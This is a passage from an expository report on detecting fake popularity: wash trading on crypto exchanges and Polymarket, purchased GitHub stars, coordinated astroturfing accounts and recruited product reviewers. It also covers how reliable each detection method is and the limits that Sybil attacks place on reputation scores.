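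Future rewards are another motive. *Network-Based Detection of Wash Trading* (Sirolly, Ma and colleagues, 2025) studied Polymarket, where each bet is a contract that pays $1 if it wins. Many users expected Polymarket to launch a cryptocurrency and give some of it to active traders, so trading more now might earn them money later. Polymarket's home page also ranks markets by their volume over the past 24 hours. Traders may also want a place on Polymarket's list of users with the most volume, a list used in *Political Orientation and Participation in Prediction Markets* (2026).

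Faking volume on Polymarket cost very little because the platform charged no trading fees at the time and didn't check identities. One group of 200 wallets (accounts on a blockchain) traded over 116 million contracts and lost $58 in total.

### Digits, round numbers and very large trades

Most exchanges that don't run on a blockchain hide who made each trade, so Cong and colleagues looked for odd patterns in trade sizes. They collected records of about 448 million trades in four cryptocurrencies on 29 exchanges between July and November 2019. Three had a license from New York State and served as the benchmark for honest trading. The researchers used web traffic to divide the 26 unregulated exchanges into 10 better-known and 16 lesser-known ones.

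They started with Benford's law, which describes the first digits of many naturally occurring numbers:

P(first digit is d) = log₁₀(1 + 1/d)

Under Benford's law, about 30.1% of numbers start with 1, 17.6% with 2 and 4.6% with 9. The law tends to hold for quantities that grow by multiplication. An amount that grows 10% a month takes over seven months to get from 1 to 2 but about one month to get from 9 to 10, so it spends much more time starting with a 1 than with a 9. A program that repeatedly trades 5 to 6 bitcoins would produce far too many trade sizes starting with 5 to fit the law.

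People also tend to trade in round amounts. On one regulated exchange, trades of exactly 0.02 bitcoins made up 16.4% of all trades between 0.015 and 0.025 bitcoins, while the most common unrounded size in that range made up 2.5%. Programs that generate fake trades usually don't use round sizes more often than others, so wash trading flattens the peaks at round sizes.

Cong and colleagues also examined the largest trades, which become rarer at a steady rate in many financial markets:

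P(size > x) ∝ x^(−α)

The exponent α is normally between 1 and 2. If it is 1.5, trades over 100 bitcoins are about 32 times rarer than trades over 10.

| Warning sign | Regulated | Better-known unregulated | Lesser-known unregulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| First digits violate Benford's law in at least one currency | 0% | 20% | 50% |
| No clustering at round sizes in any currency | 0% | 30% | 50% |
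| α outside the normal range in all four currencies | 0% | 20% | 63% |

Because these failures don't show how much of the volume was fake, the researchers estimated it from the ratio of unrounded to round volume on regulated exchanges. They treated any unrounded volume above that ratio on an unregulated exchange as fake. Suppose regulated exchanges have $7 million in unrounded trades for every $3 million in round ones. An unregulated exchange with $3 million in round trades and $27 million in unrounded ones would then have $20 million in fake volume, or 67% of its total.

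By this method, fake trades averaged over 70% of volume on the unregulated exchanges, or about 61% after adjusting for differences between exchanges such as age and web traffic. The estimate is too high if legitimate trading programs, which also use unrounded sizes, are more common on unregulated exchanges than on regulated ones. When the researchers used two regulated exchanges to predict the third, they wrongly labeled less than 5% of its volume as fake, but this check can't rule out that problem because it didn't include unregulated exchanges.

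A separate estimate based only on first digits put fake volume at 16.3%. That is probably too low, because the method misses fake trades whose first digits occur in roughly the expected proportions. The evidence that many unregulated exchanges faked volume is strong, but the amount is much less certain than the 70% figure suggests.

### Checking the tests against leaked records

Cong and colleagues couldn't check which trades were fake, but Aloosh and Li (2023) had a form of ground truth for *Direct Evidence of Bitcoin Wash Trading*. They used records from Mt. Gox, once the largest bitcoin exchange, that hackers leaked when it collapsed in 2014. The records identify the buyer's and seller's accounts for each trade. Between June 2011 and May 2013, the same account was on both sides of 115,275 trades. These made up 2.1% of trades and 1.4% of the bitcoins traded.

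Both figures are minimums, because one person could open several accounts. They are far below 70% partly for this reason, and partly because Mt. Gox had few competitors and so had less to gain from looking busy. Trades among accounts that had ever traded with themselves made up 32.5% of all trading, though much of this may have been genuine. Sirolly and colleagues first reported 32.5% as the share of self-trades. Their January revision (Sirolly, Ma and colleagues, 2026) corrected the share to 1.4% and kept the same method and main results.

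Aloosh and Li compared the self-trades with all other trades to see which statistical tests could tell them apart. Besides the three tests used by Cong and colleagues, they tried two that depend on timing. When trading is genuine, the logarithm of the number of trades in each ten-minute period should roughly follow a bell curve, and volume should have few structural breaks, which are sudden, lasting changes in its level.

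| Test | Self-trades | Other trades | Useful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from Benford's law | 69.7 | 7.9 | Yes |
| Comparisons with clustering at round sizes | 1 of 12 | 12 of 12 | Yes |
| Distance from the bell curve (number of trades) | 0.22 | 0.04 | Yes |
| Structural breaks per month (logarithm of volume) | 7.3 | 0 | Yes |
| Tail exponent α | 1.58 | 2.05 | No |

The tail test got the result backwards, clearing the self-trades and flagging the other trades as suspicious. The self-trades had an exponent between 1 and 2, the range supposed to indicate honest trading, while the exponent for the other trades fell outside it.

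Some of the useful tests worked only with the right settings. The clustering test failed until Aloosh and Li accounted for how rounding depends on the size of the trade. People may round a trade of about 1 bitcoin to a multiple of 0.1, but they are more likely to round one of about 300 bitcoins to a multiple of 10. The test for structural breaks worked on the logarithm of volume but not reliably on volume itself.

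It is also easier to tell two groups of trades apart once they have been sorted than to find fakes in a mixture. An outsider would have seen one self-trade among nearly 50 other trades, and the unusual digits would hardly have changed the overall digit counts. These tests apply to groups of trades, so they can't show that a particular trade is fake. The newer measures in *Detecting unusual trading patterns on cryptocurrency exchanges by means of complexity measures* (2026) have the same limitation.

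Aloosh and Li got closer to a practical tool by looking for ten-minute periods likely to contain wash trades. Self-trades on Mt. Gox increased the number of trades and were usually small, with a median of 0.01 bitcoins compared with 0.62 for other trades. For each period, the researchers therefore counted how many periods over roughly the previous day had both fewer trades and a larger median trade size. A high count suggests wash trading, and this index did about as well as the more elaborate tests.

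Banning the accounts responsible would have removed a lot of genuine trading, because self-trades made up only 3.35% of the average wash trader's trades. Some self-trades may also have happened by accident, when a trading program accepted its own offer.

### Scoring wallets by their partners

When records show who traded with whom, researchers can examine trading partners as well as trade sizes. Older methods look for closed loops, such as wallet A selling to B, B to C and C back to A. But an outsider who buys from one of these wallets breaks the loop. Sirolly and colleagues instead look for groups of wallets that trade mostly with one another and rarely keep what they buy.

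Each wallet starts with a score between 0 and 1. This is the share of its trading that took place in markets where it closed its position at least once, meaning that it got rid of at least 99.5% of its largest holding. A high score alone isn't suspicious. Market makers, who earn money by constantly offering to buy and sell, close positions all the time. The method therefore averages in the scores of each wallet's partners and repeats this until the scores settle:

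xᵢ ← ½ × (xᵢ⁽⁰⁾ + Σⱼ bᵢⱼxⱼ)

Here xᵢ⁽⁰⁾ is wallet i's starting score, xⱼ is the current score of partner j, and bᵢⱼ is the share of wallet i's trading that was with partner j.

Suppose a wash trader and all its partners start at 0.95. The wash trader's new score is ½ × (0.95 + 0.95) = 0.95. A market maker also starts at 0.95, but its partners are ordinary bettors at 0.10, so its score drops to ½ × (0.95 + 0.10) = 0.525. The bettors' scores rise in the same round because they traded with the market maker, and their higher scores then raise the market maker's score a little. If the bettors trade with nobody else, the market maker settles at 0.67 and the bettors at 0.38. On Polymarket, the scores settled after 12 rounds.

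A trade counts as a likely wash trade if both wallets' scores reach a threshold. The researchers choose a threshold between 0.8 and 0.99 for each market, so that the suspected wallets trade as little as possible with everyone else. If the suspected wallets do more than 10% of their trading with others at every threshold, the method flags no trades in that market.

From November 2022 to October 2025, the method flagged nearly 25% of all contracts traded on Polymarket and 14% of 1.26 million wallets. The weekly share of contracts flagged peaked near 60% in December 2024, fell below 5% by May 2025 and rose to about 20% in early October. Over the whole period, the method flagged 45% of contracts traded in sports markets and 3% in cryptocurrency markets.

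These percentages are based on the number of contracts traded, not their dollar value, and wash traders often chose contracts that cost a fraction of a cent. In a market on whether Nicolae Ciucă would win Romania's presidential election, people traded 326.5 million contracts worth $2.6 million. The method flagged 98.5% of that volume.

### How reliable the Polymarket estimates are

Nobody knows for certain which Polymarket trades are wash trades, and Fortune (2025) reports that the researchers describe their figures as estimates. The result depends partly on the threshold. With one threshold for all markets, the method flags 29.2% of volume at 0.9 and 18% at 0.99.

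The best check uses payments between wallets, which the scores don't use. Sirolly and colleagues found 1,028 wallets, connected by direct payments, that had traded $407 million worth of contracts and lost only $511. The method flagged 99.9% of the trading within this network. The researchers also identified groups by similar names, trading statistics and shared partners. They then compared their method with an older one that looks for sets of trades that leave everyone's position unchanged.

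| Group (the researchers' label) | Wallets | Flagged by partner scores | Flagged by the older method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lander | 109,142 | 93.3% | 0.0% |
| zhongxin | 492 | 99.8% | 97.0% |
| TwoTrade | 890 | 8.7% | 72.2% |
| monasa | 1,816 | 0.0% | 30.0% |

High recall on some of these groups is unsurprising, because the researchers had partly found them by following who traded with whom. The failures are more informative. TwoTrade's wallets traded in triangles but sometimes left one unfinished, which lowered their scores. The wallet at the center of monasa sold about 12,000 contracts and bought them back 280 times, but it never closed its position because it always kept at least 3,000. Other wash traders could do the same. The fall in flagged trades in mid-2025 may therefore mean that Polymarket stopped wash traders, or that they learned to avoid the patterns that get flagged.

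Precision is harder to judge. Among wallets that had closed a position, 44% of high-scoring wallets typically did so within a minute, compared with 6% of low-scoring ones. The method doesn't use speed, so the difference supports its results, but honest trading programs are fast too. The method flagged nothing in Polymarket's three largest markets, all about the 2024 US presidential election or the inauguration. Chaos Labs, a cryptocurrency research firm, had concluded that about a third of the volume in the presidential market was likely fake. According to TokenPost, the statistician Harry Crane considers claims of manipulation exaggerated or politically driven.

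Later studies get different figures, partly because they look for different things. *Whether Is Not When* (2026) applies the same formula to a smaller set of markets and flags 13.8% of contracts. *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market* (2026) counts only self-trades and trades that two wallets quickly reversed, and reports a median of 0.97% across 600 markets. That median is compatible with the 25% figure because it describes a typical market, and Sirolly and colleagues found no wash trades in more than 90% of markets.

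A simpler test takes the share of a wallet's trading done with each partner, squares each share, and adds up the results. A wallet that splits its trading equally between two partners scores 0.5, and one that splits it equally among ten scores 0.1. In *The Favorite-Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (2026), wallets scoring at least 0.5 made up 17.7% of all wallets but 3.9% of the money spent. Any wallet that has traded with only one partner scores 1, so this test probably flags many beginners.

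*Polymarket-v1 Database* (2026) provides another test, which looks for trading loops of up to five steps. The paper notes that nobody has checked the test's precision or recall against confirmed cases. Volume can also be wrong without any fakery. Polymarket's raw records contain both sides of each trade, so adding them up counts each trade twice, as *Market Attention and Information Quality in On-Chain Prediction Markets* (2026) points out. A defender should therefore check how volume is counted before searching for wash trades.

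### What carries over to votes and stars

Every vote or star counts as one, so tests of first digits, round sizes and tails don't work on individual ones. A software registry could compare its packages' total downloads with Benford's law. But genuine totals may not follow the law if most of them fall in a narrow range, and a mismatch wouldn't show which packages had fake downloads.

Timing transfers better to votes, since a site can count them in ten-minute periods just as Aloosh and Li counted trades. A mention in the news can also cause a sudden jump in votes, so the site needs a second clue, comparable to the small trade sizes on Mt. Gox. One option is the age of the voters' accounts. For each period, the site could count how many periods in the previous day had both fewer votes and a higher median account age. It should first test this on fake votes it has planted itself, since a new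 account may well be genuine.

The method Cong and colleagues used to estimate fake trading volume could also be used to estimate fake stars. Suppose trusted software projects have about 5 stars for every 100 users. A project with 2,000 users should then have about 100 stars. If it has 600, the other 500 may be fake, or they may come from people who like the idea but don't use the software. The method has the same weakness on unregulated exchanges, where it can mistake trades by honest programs for fake ones.

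Closed groups are harder to find among votes, because a trade connects two wallets while a vote connects an account with an item. For votes and stars, a defender can treat accounts as partners if they support the same items, which is the idea behind lockstep detection. Citations are more like trades, since one researcher cites another. Each researcher's starting score could be the share of their citations that go to people who cite them back. Members of a citation ring would keep high scores, and someone who exchanges a few citations but mostly cites outsiders would not. A small specialty might look just like a ring, though, so a high score should lead to a closer look rather than a penalty.

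Voters also have no positions to close, so their starting score must be based on something else. Sirolly and colleagues suggest using the gap between a wallet's creation time and those of its trading partners. This might have caught the monasa group, whose central wallet traded with 1,811 others, all created within 18 minutes of each other. Many voting sites already record when each account opened.

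### Adding purchase, refund and listening records

A wash trade leaves everyone's real position in the market unchanged. A voter has no market position, but other records can show whether the voter gave anything up, such as money for a purchase or time spent listening. A purchase resembles a wash trade if the buyer gets the money back, as does a play if nobody was listening.

A shop could give each reviewer a starting score equal to the share of their five-star purchases that were refunded. Counting only five-star purchases makes sense because customers who return a product they dislike usually don't praise it. The shop could score each seller based on the same share of their five-star sales, then apply Sirolly and colleagues' formula. A reviewer who starts at 0.90 and buys only from sellers at 0.90 would stay at 0.90. An honest but indecisive shopper who also starts at 0.90 but buys from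 sellers at 0.05 would drop to 0.475 in the first round.

This test fails if the seller repays the reviewer through a separate payment service, because the shop then has no record of a refund. A payment company might see a seller sending many people the exact price of the same product, but it wouldn't know who left reviews. The two companies would have to combine their records, which could expose the purchases of many honest customers.

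Music services have more complete records, including how long each play lasted, which can be used like the size of a trade. If a service counts a play after 30 seconds, it can look for accounts that usually stop just after that point. A devoted fan may play one singer all day, but probably won't stop every song at 31 seconds. An attacker can avoid this check by playing each song to the end, but then one account can fit only 480 plays of a three-minute song into a day, instead of 2,880 plays of 30 seconds.

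On Polymarket, markets with heavy trading relative to the number of outstanding contracts tended to have more flagged trades. The equivalent warning sign for a software registry is a package with many downloads but few working installations. This comparison works best between similar packages, because some companies' automated systems legitimately download the same package many times a day. An attacker who can fake a download may also be able to fake a report that the program ran, so the registry should check whether those reports come from long-standing users.

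Votes on a chatbot's answers leave no record of a purchase or refund, but the developer knows how long each person took to vote. Most people need more than a minute to read a 400-word answer. An account that repeatedly votes on such answers within three seconds belongs to a bot or to someone who isn't reading them. The share of an account's votes that come too quickly could serve as its starting score, though an attacker can avoid detection by adding a delay.

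## Finding accounts that act together

Someone who sells votes can make each account look real, for example by having it wait a minute before each vote, but still has to send many accounts to the same item, usually before a deadline. If 100 accounts keep voting for the same answers in the same week, those delays do very little to hide them. Researchers therefore increasingly look for suspicious groups instead of judging accounts or reviews one at a time.

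### Why one review reveals so little

In *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'* (2025), Meng, Harvey and colleagues asked 288 adults in the UK to pick out the fakes among 50 reviews of home and kitchen products. Half the reviews came from Amazon. OpenAI's o1 model wrote the rest, with instructions to use slang, vary the length and make about five mistakes in every ten reviews. The participants were right 50.8% of the time, about the same as guessing. They labeled 36% of the fake reviews and 34% of the real ones as fake.

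Seven language models did no better, with accuracy between 36% and 50%. On average they caught only 9% of the fake reviews, because most rarely labeled a review as fake. These were general-purpose models from early 2025, and the test included only 50 reviews. Meng and colleagues also cite a study in which a specially trained detector did well, though others found that detectors can fail when the text comes from an unfamiliar model.

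A perfect detector of AI writing would still miss the many bought reviews that people write. The economist Brett Hollenbeck explains in Nautilus' *How can we spot fake product reviews?* that paid reviewers have a strong financial incentive to write something that will pass Amazon's filter. Such a detector also couldn't judge votes and stars, which have no text.

### How StarScout searches GitHub

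StarScout, a tool by He, Kapravelos and colleagues, searched 326 million GitHub stars from July 2019 to December 2024 for two signs that they were fake.

The first sign is low activity. StarScout looks for accounts that have starred one project and done at most one other thing, in that project on the same day. Some of these accounts belong to real people who tried GitHub once and left, so StarScout ignores projects with fewer than 50 suspicious stars. It uses 50 because sellers usually offer at least that many.

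The second sign is lockstep. StarScout looks for at least 50 accounts and at least ten projects, where each project got stars from at least 25 of those accounts within a 30-day period, which can differ between projects. Because a project needs stars from only half of a 50-account group, StarScout can still catch a seller who rotates accounts.

Suppose 50 developers each have an independent 10% chance of starring any new project in its first month. A project would get five stars from them on average, and the chance of it getting 25 or more is about one in a trillion. But a group can also match the pattern innocently, for example if a programming course asks its 50 students to star ten projects on a reading list. The rule is also of little use for very large groups, since any ten busy projects can each get 25 stars a month from a million accounts.

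StarScout can't check every combination of accounts and projects, so it uses CopyCatch, an algorithm Facebook has used to detect fake likes. CopyCatch starts from one project and repeatedly adjusts the time window and the group to find the largest match. This is fast, but it can miss groups.

Fake accounts also star famous projects to look normal, so a project with some fake stars may not have bought any. StarScout therefore applies a filter for likely campaigns. A project passes only if it meets both conditions:

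- In at least one month, it got more than 50 suspected fake stars, and these made up more than half of its new stars.
- Suspected fakes make up more than 10% of all its stars.

A project with 20,000 genuine stars and 300 fake ones fails the second condition, so StarScout doesn't treat it as a buyer.

| | Before the filter | After the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected fake stars | 6.0 million | 3.81 million |
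| Projects | 26,254 | 18,617 |
| Flagged projects since deleted | 70% | 90% |
| Deleted, among those with the low-activity sign | 14% | 79% |
| Deleted, among those with the lockstep sign | 82% | 91% |

In a random sample of GitHub projects with at least 50 stars, 5% had disappeared, so the low-activity sign is weak evidence without the filter.

### How reliable StarScout is

He, Kapravelos and colleagues measured StarScout's recall on a known malware campaign, the Stargazer Ghost Network. StarScout found 688 of the network's 847 projects (81%) and 76% of its 15,672 accounts. But every project in this test had more than 50 stars from the network, so the test left out the small purchases that StarScout ignores by design. StarScout's recall for all fake stars is probably lower.

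Precision is harder to measure. The 90% deletion rate is strong evidence that most flagged projects were bad, but projects can disappear for many reasons. Many of the deleted projects had names that advertised pirated software, cryptocurrency bots or game cheats, and the researchers suspect that most contained malware.

The deletion rate is much weaker evidence about the 1,783 flagged projects that were still online. The researchers point out that even 99% precision would leave about 180 wrongly flagged projects. Since GitHub rarely deletes honest projects, most of those 180 would still be online and would make up about a tenth of the flagged projects there. An accusation based only on StarScout is therefore more likely to be wrong when the project is still online, which is also when it could do the most harm to the project's reputation.

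Fake stars made up at most about 1% of all stars in any month, but they were concentrated in certain projects. In July 2024, about 17% of the projects that gained at least 50 stars had signs of a fake-star campaign. The researchers found only 78 of the flagged projects on GitHub's trending page, where they could reach a wide audience. This is probably an undercount, because their archive of the page covered only five programming languages.

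The researchers also tested whether fake stars attract real ones. When a project gained 1% more real stars in one month, it typically gained 0.36% more the next month and 0.15% more the month after. When it gained 1% more fake stars, it typically gained 0.07% and 0.03% more real stars in those months, about a fifth as much. After that, projects that had gained more fake stars gained slightly fewer real ones.

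This doesn't prove that fake stars drive people away, because someone who buys stars may also neglect the project. The short-term benefit is uncertain too. The analysis counts any fake star that StarScout missed as real, so some of the apparent new interest may come from the same seller.

### Political campaigns that pose as ordinary people

Researchers have unusually reliable evidence of which accounts took part in one astroturfing campaign. South Korea's intelligence service secretly tried to influence the country's 2012 national elections, and investigators later recovered the names of its Twitter accounts from agents' laptops. Keller, Schoch and colleagues (2019) explain in *It's not easy to spot disinformation on Twitter* that an account may reveal little on its own, but a group posting the same message at the same time is a clear warning sign.

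Schoch, Keller and colleagues (2022), in *Coordination patterns reveal online political astroturfing across the world*, used a method first developed on the South Korean case to study other campaigns, most of which Twitter had identified. They connected two accounts if either of these happened:

- **Co-tweeting:** both posted the same message within one minute.
- **Co-retweeting:** both shared the same post within one minute, and did this with at least ten posts.

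Any account with at least one connection counted as detected. Across the 33 campaigns with at least 50,000 tweets, this rule found 74% of the accounts on average. For a Russian campaign aimed at the US, it found over 80%. It also wrongly flagged about 1% of an equally large group of ordinary American users who tweeted about as often as the campaign's accounts.

The researchers argue that campaigns leave these traces because their workers don't care much about the cause. A worker who must run 20 accounts has little reason to invent a different opinion for each, and the organizer can't easily check how much effort the worker put in. Many campaign accounts also posted mainly during office hours and went quiet on local days off.

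Twitter might have found the campaigns with a similar method, which would make the 74% figure partly circular. The South Korean case doesn't have this problem. Twitter also released some connected Iranian accounts months apart, which suggests that it wasn't relying on co-tweeting at the time.

The false-alarm rate may be higher than 1% in a search of a whole social network, because an ordinary user is more likely to match somebody by chance among 10 million accounts than among a few thousand. A site should measure false alarms at the scale it plans to search.

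A detector's test data should include the genuine users who are hardest to distinguish from fakes. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026) recommends testing detectors on genuine users who post as often as bots, and on data from a later period than the training data. Random samples of users can make a detector look better than it is.

Co-tweeting doesn't work for stars and votes, because it relies on two people rarely writing the same sentence in the same minute. Every upvote is the same, so a site has to look for repetition, as with co-retweeting. Two accounts that vote within a minute of each other on ten obscure answers are worth investigating, whereas a shared vote for one popular answer isn't evidence of coordination.

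### Products that share reviewers

He, Hollenbeck and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting fake review buyers using network structure*, looked for groups of products instead of groups of accounts. They used the roughly 1,500 Amazon products whose sellers had recruited reviewers on Facebook, and 2,714 competing products. They connected two products if the products shared a reviewer.

The most useful measure was the clustering coefficient, which shows how often the products that share reviewers with a given product also share reviewers with one another. Suppose a stapler shares reviewers with four other products, which form six possible pairs. If five of those pairs also share reviewers, the stapler's clustering coefficient is 5 ÷ 6 = 0.83. A stapler with honest reviews would usually score much lower, because its customers review all sorts of unrelated things. Sellers who recruit reviewers on Facebook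 draw on the same small pool, so their products tend to score higher.

The second most useful measure gives a product a high score if its neighbors also have high scores, much like the method that scores Polymarket wallets by their trading partners. The researchers trained classifiers on different kinds of information and tested them on products not used in training.

| Information used | Fake-review buyers caught | Competing products flagged |
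|---|---|---|
| Shared reviewers | 80% | 16% |
| Ratings, timing and similar data | 75% | 14% |
| Review text | 56% | 7% |
| All of these and images | 83% | 12% |

Using shared reviewers was only slightly more accurate than using ratings and timing (82% overall, compared with 81%). The better reason to use them is that they are hard to disguise. A seller can easily reword a review, but avoiding shared reviewers means finding people who don't work for other sellers.

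The classifier's precision would be much lower on a typical shop, because sellers had bought fake reviews for over a third of the products in this sample. If sellers had bought them for only 5% of a shop's products, about 27% of the best version's flags would be correct. The real figure could be somewhat higher, since sellers of some competing products may have bought reviews that the researchers didn't know about.

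A shop without ground truth can still look for tight clusters. In a larger set of about 65,000 home and kitchen products, two of 20 clusters held 3.4% of the products but about 70% of those the classifier flagged. This overlap is weaker evidence than it seems, because the clustering and the classifier both used shared reviewers.

In *Leveraging Public Traces to Monitor Fake-review Campaigns*, Overgoor, Tosyali and colleagues (2026) used only public data to identify 92.2% of a set of reviewers known to have been recruited. Of the 100 most suspicious bursts of reviews, 87 were for products that the researchers had independently seen in Facebook recruitment groups. The other 13 may be false alarms or campaigns that recruited elsewhere. Lower-ranked bursts are probably less reliable signs of a campaign.

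Overgoor and colleagues estimate that about one in eight five-star reviews from verified purchases on Amazon belongs to a group with strong signs of recruitment. Meng and colleagues recommend verifying purchases as a defense against AI-written reviews, but recruited reviewers buy the product, so they pass this check. Verification does make fake reviews more expensive, and searching for groups can find the fake reviews that people still pay for.

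### How attackers can avoid detection

Sellers can hire real people, whose accounts are convincing. On GitHub, accounts with the lockstep sign stayed active about as long as ordinary ones, and about 15% of all accounts in suspected campaigns also created projects and uploaded code. Hiring people doesn't hide a group if the same people work for many buyers, as the Amazon results show. Using each person less often hides the group better but costs more. The accounts in StarScout's campaigns gave about 13 suspected fake stars each, so a seller who retired every account after three stars would need about four times as many accounts.

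A seller can stay below StarScout's lockstep threshold by sending fewer than 25 stars a month from the same group of accounts to any one project. At 20 a month, 500 stars would take just over two years. That might suit a company building a reputation, but not someone spreading malware from a project that GitHub may soon delete. An attacker whose bet on a chatbot ranking settles on a fixed date can't wait either.

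The argument that workers are too lazy to vary their posts is weaker for AI-run personas, because a language model can write 20 versions of a post as easily as one. *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation* (2026) reports that coordinated accounts already adjust their timing and language to imitate genuine communities.

Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026), in *TeleTwin*, measured how much this helps. They collected posts from 195 public Telegram channels about the conflicts involving Israel, Gaza and Iran, then added AI-written campaigns about fictional subjects to a copy of the data. Most campaigns had ten channels, each publishing ten ordinary posts a day as cover. The scores below show how well each detector ranked the fake channels above the real ones. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance.

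| What the detector looks for | Easy campaign | Score | Harder campaign | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical text | Copied posts | 1.00 | Reworded posts | 0.36–0.53 |
| Matching times | Posts within five minutes | 0.95–0.97 | Posts spread over six hours | 0.42–0.54 |
| Similar meaning | Four campaign posts a day | 1.00 | One vague campaign post a day | 0.87–0.94 |

Comparing meanings worked even when half of a campaign's channels wrote in Russian and half in English. But for the quiet campaigns, a score of 0.94 still means that about 6% of real channels, or about 12 of 195, rank as more suspicious than a typical fake one. Someone who checked the ten most suspicious channels would find one fake at most.

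To catch 80% of the channels in the hardest campaign, the detector also had to flag about 17% of the real channels. It wrongly flagged 30% of channels devoted to alternative views of geopolitics but none of the eight Israeli channels. A detector based on shared words had a different bias, and flagged five of the eight Israeli channels during the June 2025 war between Iran and Israel. A site that uses such a detector should therefore check the detector's errors separately for each community.

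The researchers also tested the detectors in a simulation where a language model wrote the ordinary posts too. Every detector failed, mainly because the simulated channels were about 40 times more similar to one another than real ones. Detection may get harder on real sites if more honest people use the same few models to write their posts.

Real campaigns are often much clumsier than these experiments. *One Network, Three Ballots* (2026), a report by the security company Alethea, describes a Russian operation on X in October 2026. More than 1,000 accounts each posted about once every 14 minutes, which might not look unusual for one account. Together they produced about 80 posts a minute, all promoting messages from a few dozen fake personas. Most of the accounts were created on the same day. By October 10, X had suspended many of them, leaving about 38,000 of an estimated 150,000 posts visible.

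Smaller operations are harder to find this way. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026) reports that an Iranian network used seven fake journalists to publish nearly 100 articles. Seven accounts are too few to meet a threshold of 50. A Russian group ran a fake research center in Latin America with help from people who didn't know whom they were working for. These people have real accounts and may hold the opinions they express.

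### When honest people coordinate

Genuine users also act together, as when fans agree on a time to vote, a charity sends supporters a link, or a software company announces a new project to thousands of customers at once. *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior and Information Spreading on Twitter* (2025) treats coordination, inauthenticity and harm as three separate questions. Activists can coordinate under their own names, and someone can deceive people with a single fake account without coordinating with anyone. The paper notes that researchers have detected coordination well but have had only limited success in telling authentic coordination from inauthentic.

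Schoch and colleagues tested one genuine movement, a German campaign in which people encouraged one another to get vaccinated against COVID-19. Its members rarely posted the same thing within a minute of each other, and they co-tweeted and co-retweeted about as often as random samples of users. This is encouraging, but it is only one campaign, and its supporters wrote personal messages. A genuine movement that asks everyone to click the same button at 8 p.m. would look much more like a paid one.

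If the same accounts act together on several unrelated items, that is better evidence of fake activity than a single burst. A product launch can explain why 200 people starred one project in one day, but not why the same 200 also starred a casino app, a game cheat and a cryptocurrency wallet that month. The site should also check for a public call to vote, such as in a newsletter or livestream, before it treats a burst as fake.

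Even then, fake and honest support can be hard to separate, because people persuaded by a campaign can look like part of it. In the Telegram simulation, some ordinary channels began repeating a campaign's claims after seeing them, and the detector wrongly flagged some of these channels.

### What a site should do with a flagged group

Suppose a site has 10,000 accounts, of which 1% are fake. A detector with 90% recall that wrongly flags 2% of honest accounts would flag 90 fake accounts and 198 honest ones, so its precision would be only 31%.

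A second check can help a lot if it uses different information. Suppose 80% of the flagged fakes share a device with another flagged account, but only 5% of the flagged honest users do. Keeping only the accounts that share a device leaves 72 fakes and about 10 honest people, so precision rises to 88%. But the checks must be independent. Students who star the same ten projects for a course may also share the university's computers, so both checks would flag them.

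At 31% precision, a site can justify reviewing the flagged accounts more closely, asking their owners to verify a phone number, or temporarily giving their votes less weight. An honest user loses little from any of these. A ban needs better evidence, such as payment records or a large set of accounts controlled from one device. He, Kapravelos and colleagues say that StarScout's results alone are not enough for disciplinary action, which would usually require private information such as IP addresses.

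Suspicious stars can also help a site find malicious projects. The researchers found some on GitHub that had lost all their stars but were still available to download, and suspect that GitHub had removed the fake accounts without checking what they were promoting. The researchers didn't report projects for suspicious stars alone. After further checks, including malware scans, they reported 130 phishing projects to GitHub, all of which were gone by August 2025.

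The security company Socket uses StarScout's results to warn customers whose software depends on a project with a suspected campaign. The warning reached 283 of about two million software inventories. A developer who receives a false warning loses some time reviewing code, which is a small harm compared with installing malware.

Penalizing a seller or a project's owner is riskier than discounting the stars, because a rival may have bought the fakes. He, Hollenbeck and colleagues warn that banning sellers would give their competitors a reason to frame them, and suggest ranking suspected products lower in search results instead. A mistakenly lowered ranking does less harm than a mistaken ban, but a rival could still benefit from it.

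Framing a rival for buying fake popularity is also much cheaper on GitHub than on Amazon. Stars cost far less than reviews, and just over 50 in one month can be enough for StarScout to flag a small project. GitHub should therefore discount the suspicious stars but not otherwise lower the project's position, unless it has evidence that the owner bought them.

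## Designing a score that fake accounts cannot easily move

After discounting the fakes it can find, a site still has to decide how much each remaining account should count. If anyone can open accounts for free and all accounts count equally, no formula can protect the score. Suppose 1,000 people vote for an app. A rival can open 1,001 accounts with the same mix of ages, voting times and other votes, and a formula that uses only this information gives no basis for trusting the original voters more. Two theorems make the problem precise, and their assumptions show what a site can change.

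### What free identities make impossible

Douceur (2002), in *The Sybil Attack*, considered a network of computers with no central authority, whose members know one another only through messages. A member can test a newcomer directly, for example with a puzzle that takes a certain amount of computing. An attacker with 50 times the computing power of the weakest honest member can pass as 50 members. This limit holds only if all newcomers take the test at the same time. Otherwise the attacker can solve one puzzle after another and create any number of identities.

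Members can instead vouch for newcomers. But if a newcomer needs only ten members to vouch for it, ten conspirators can admit as many fakes as they like. Even one attacker with a weak computer can get fakes admitted if honest members run their tests at different times. With 1,000 such members, the attacker can pass the tests of ten at a time and gain 100 identities.

Douceur concludes that such a network can prevent these attacks only if its members have nearly equal resources, everyone tests all newcomers at the same time, and each newcomer needs more members to vouch for it than the network has faulty members. Large networks can't realistically meet these conditions.

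The theorem doesn't strictly apply to a voting site, because the site has a central authority. But a site that only asks newcomers to solve a CAPTCHA is in much the same position as a system without one, because anyone who solves one CAPTCHA can solve more and open more accounts.

Cheng and Friedman (2005) proved a related result about reputation, which Loiseau (2016) presents in *Network Economics*. Members state how much they trust one another, and a formula turns these statements into a ranking. A formula is symmetric if swapping members' names leaves the ranking the same apart from the names, so nobody has special status. An attacker can create extra accounts and divide the trust received from real members among those accounts. A formula is "rank-sybilproof" if none of the attacker's accounts can overtake a member who previously ranked above the attacker.

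No symmetric formula is rank-sybilproof, apart from useless ones such as ranking everyone equally. An attacker could use fake accounts to build a replica of the whole network, including its top member. A symmetric formula can't distinguish the replica of that member from the original, so it ranks both equally high. The theorem holds even if the attacker can add only one account. *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* (Stannat, Ileri and colleagues, 2021) points out that the theorem applies to global rankings, not to scores that each member calculates from their own point of view.

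A site therefore has to give up something. It can trust some accounts more than others, or it can make accounts expensive.

### Medians, trimmed means and priors

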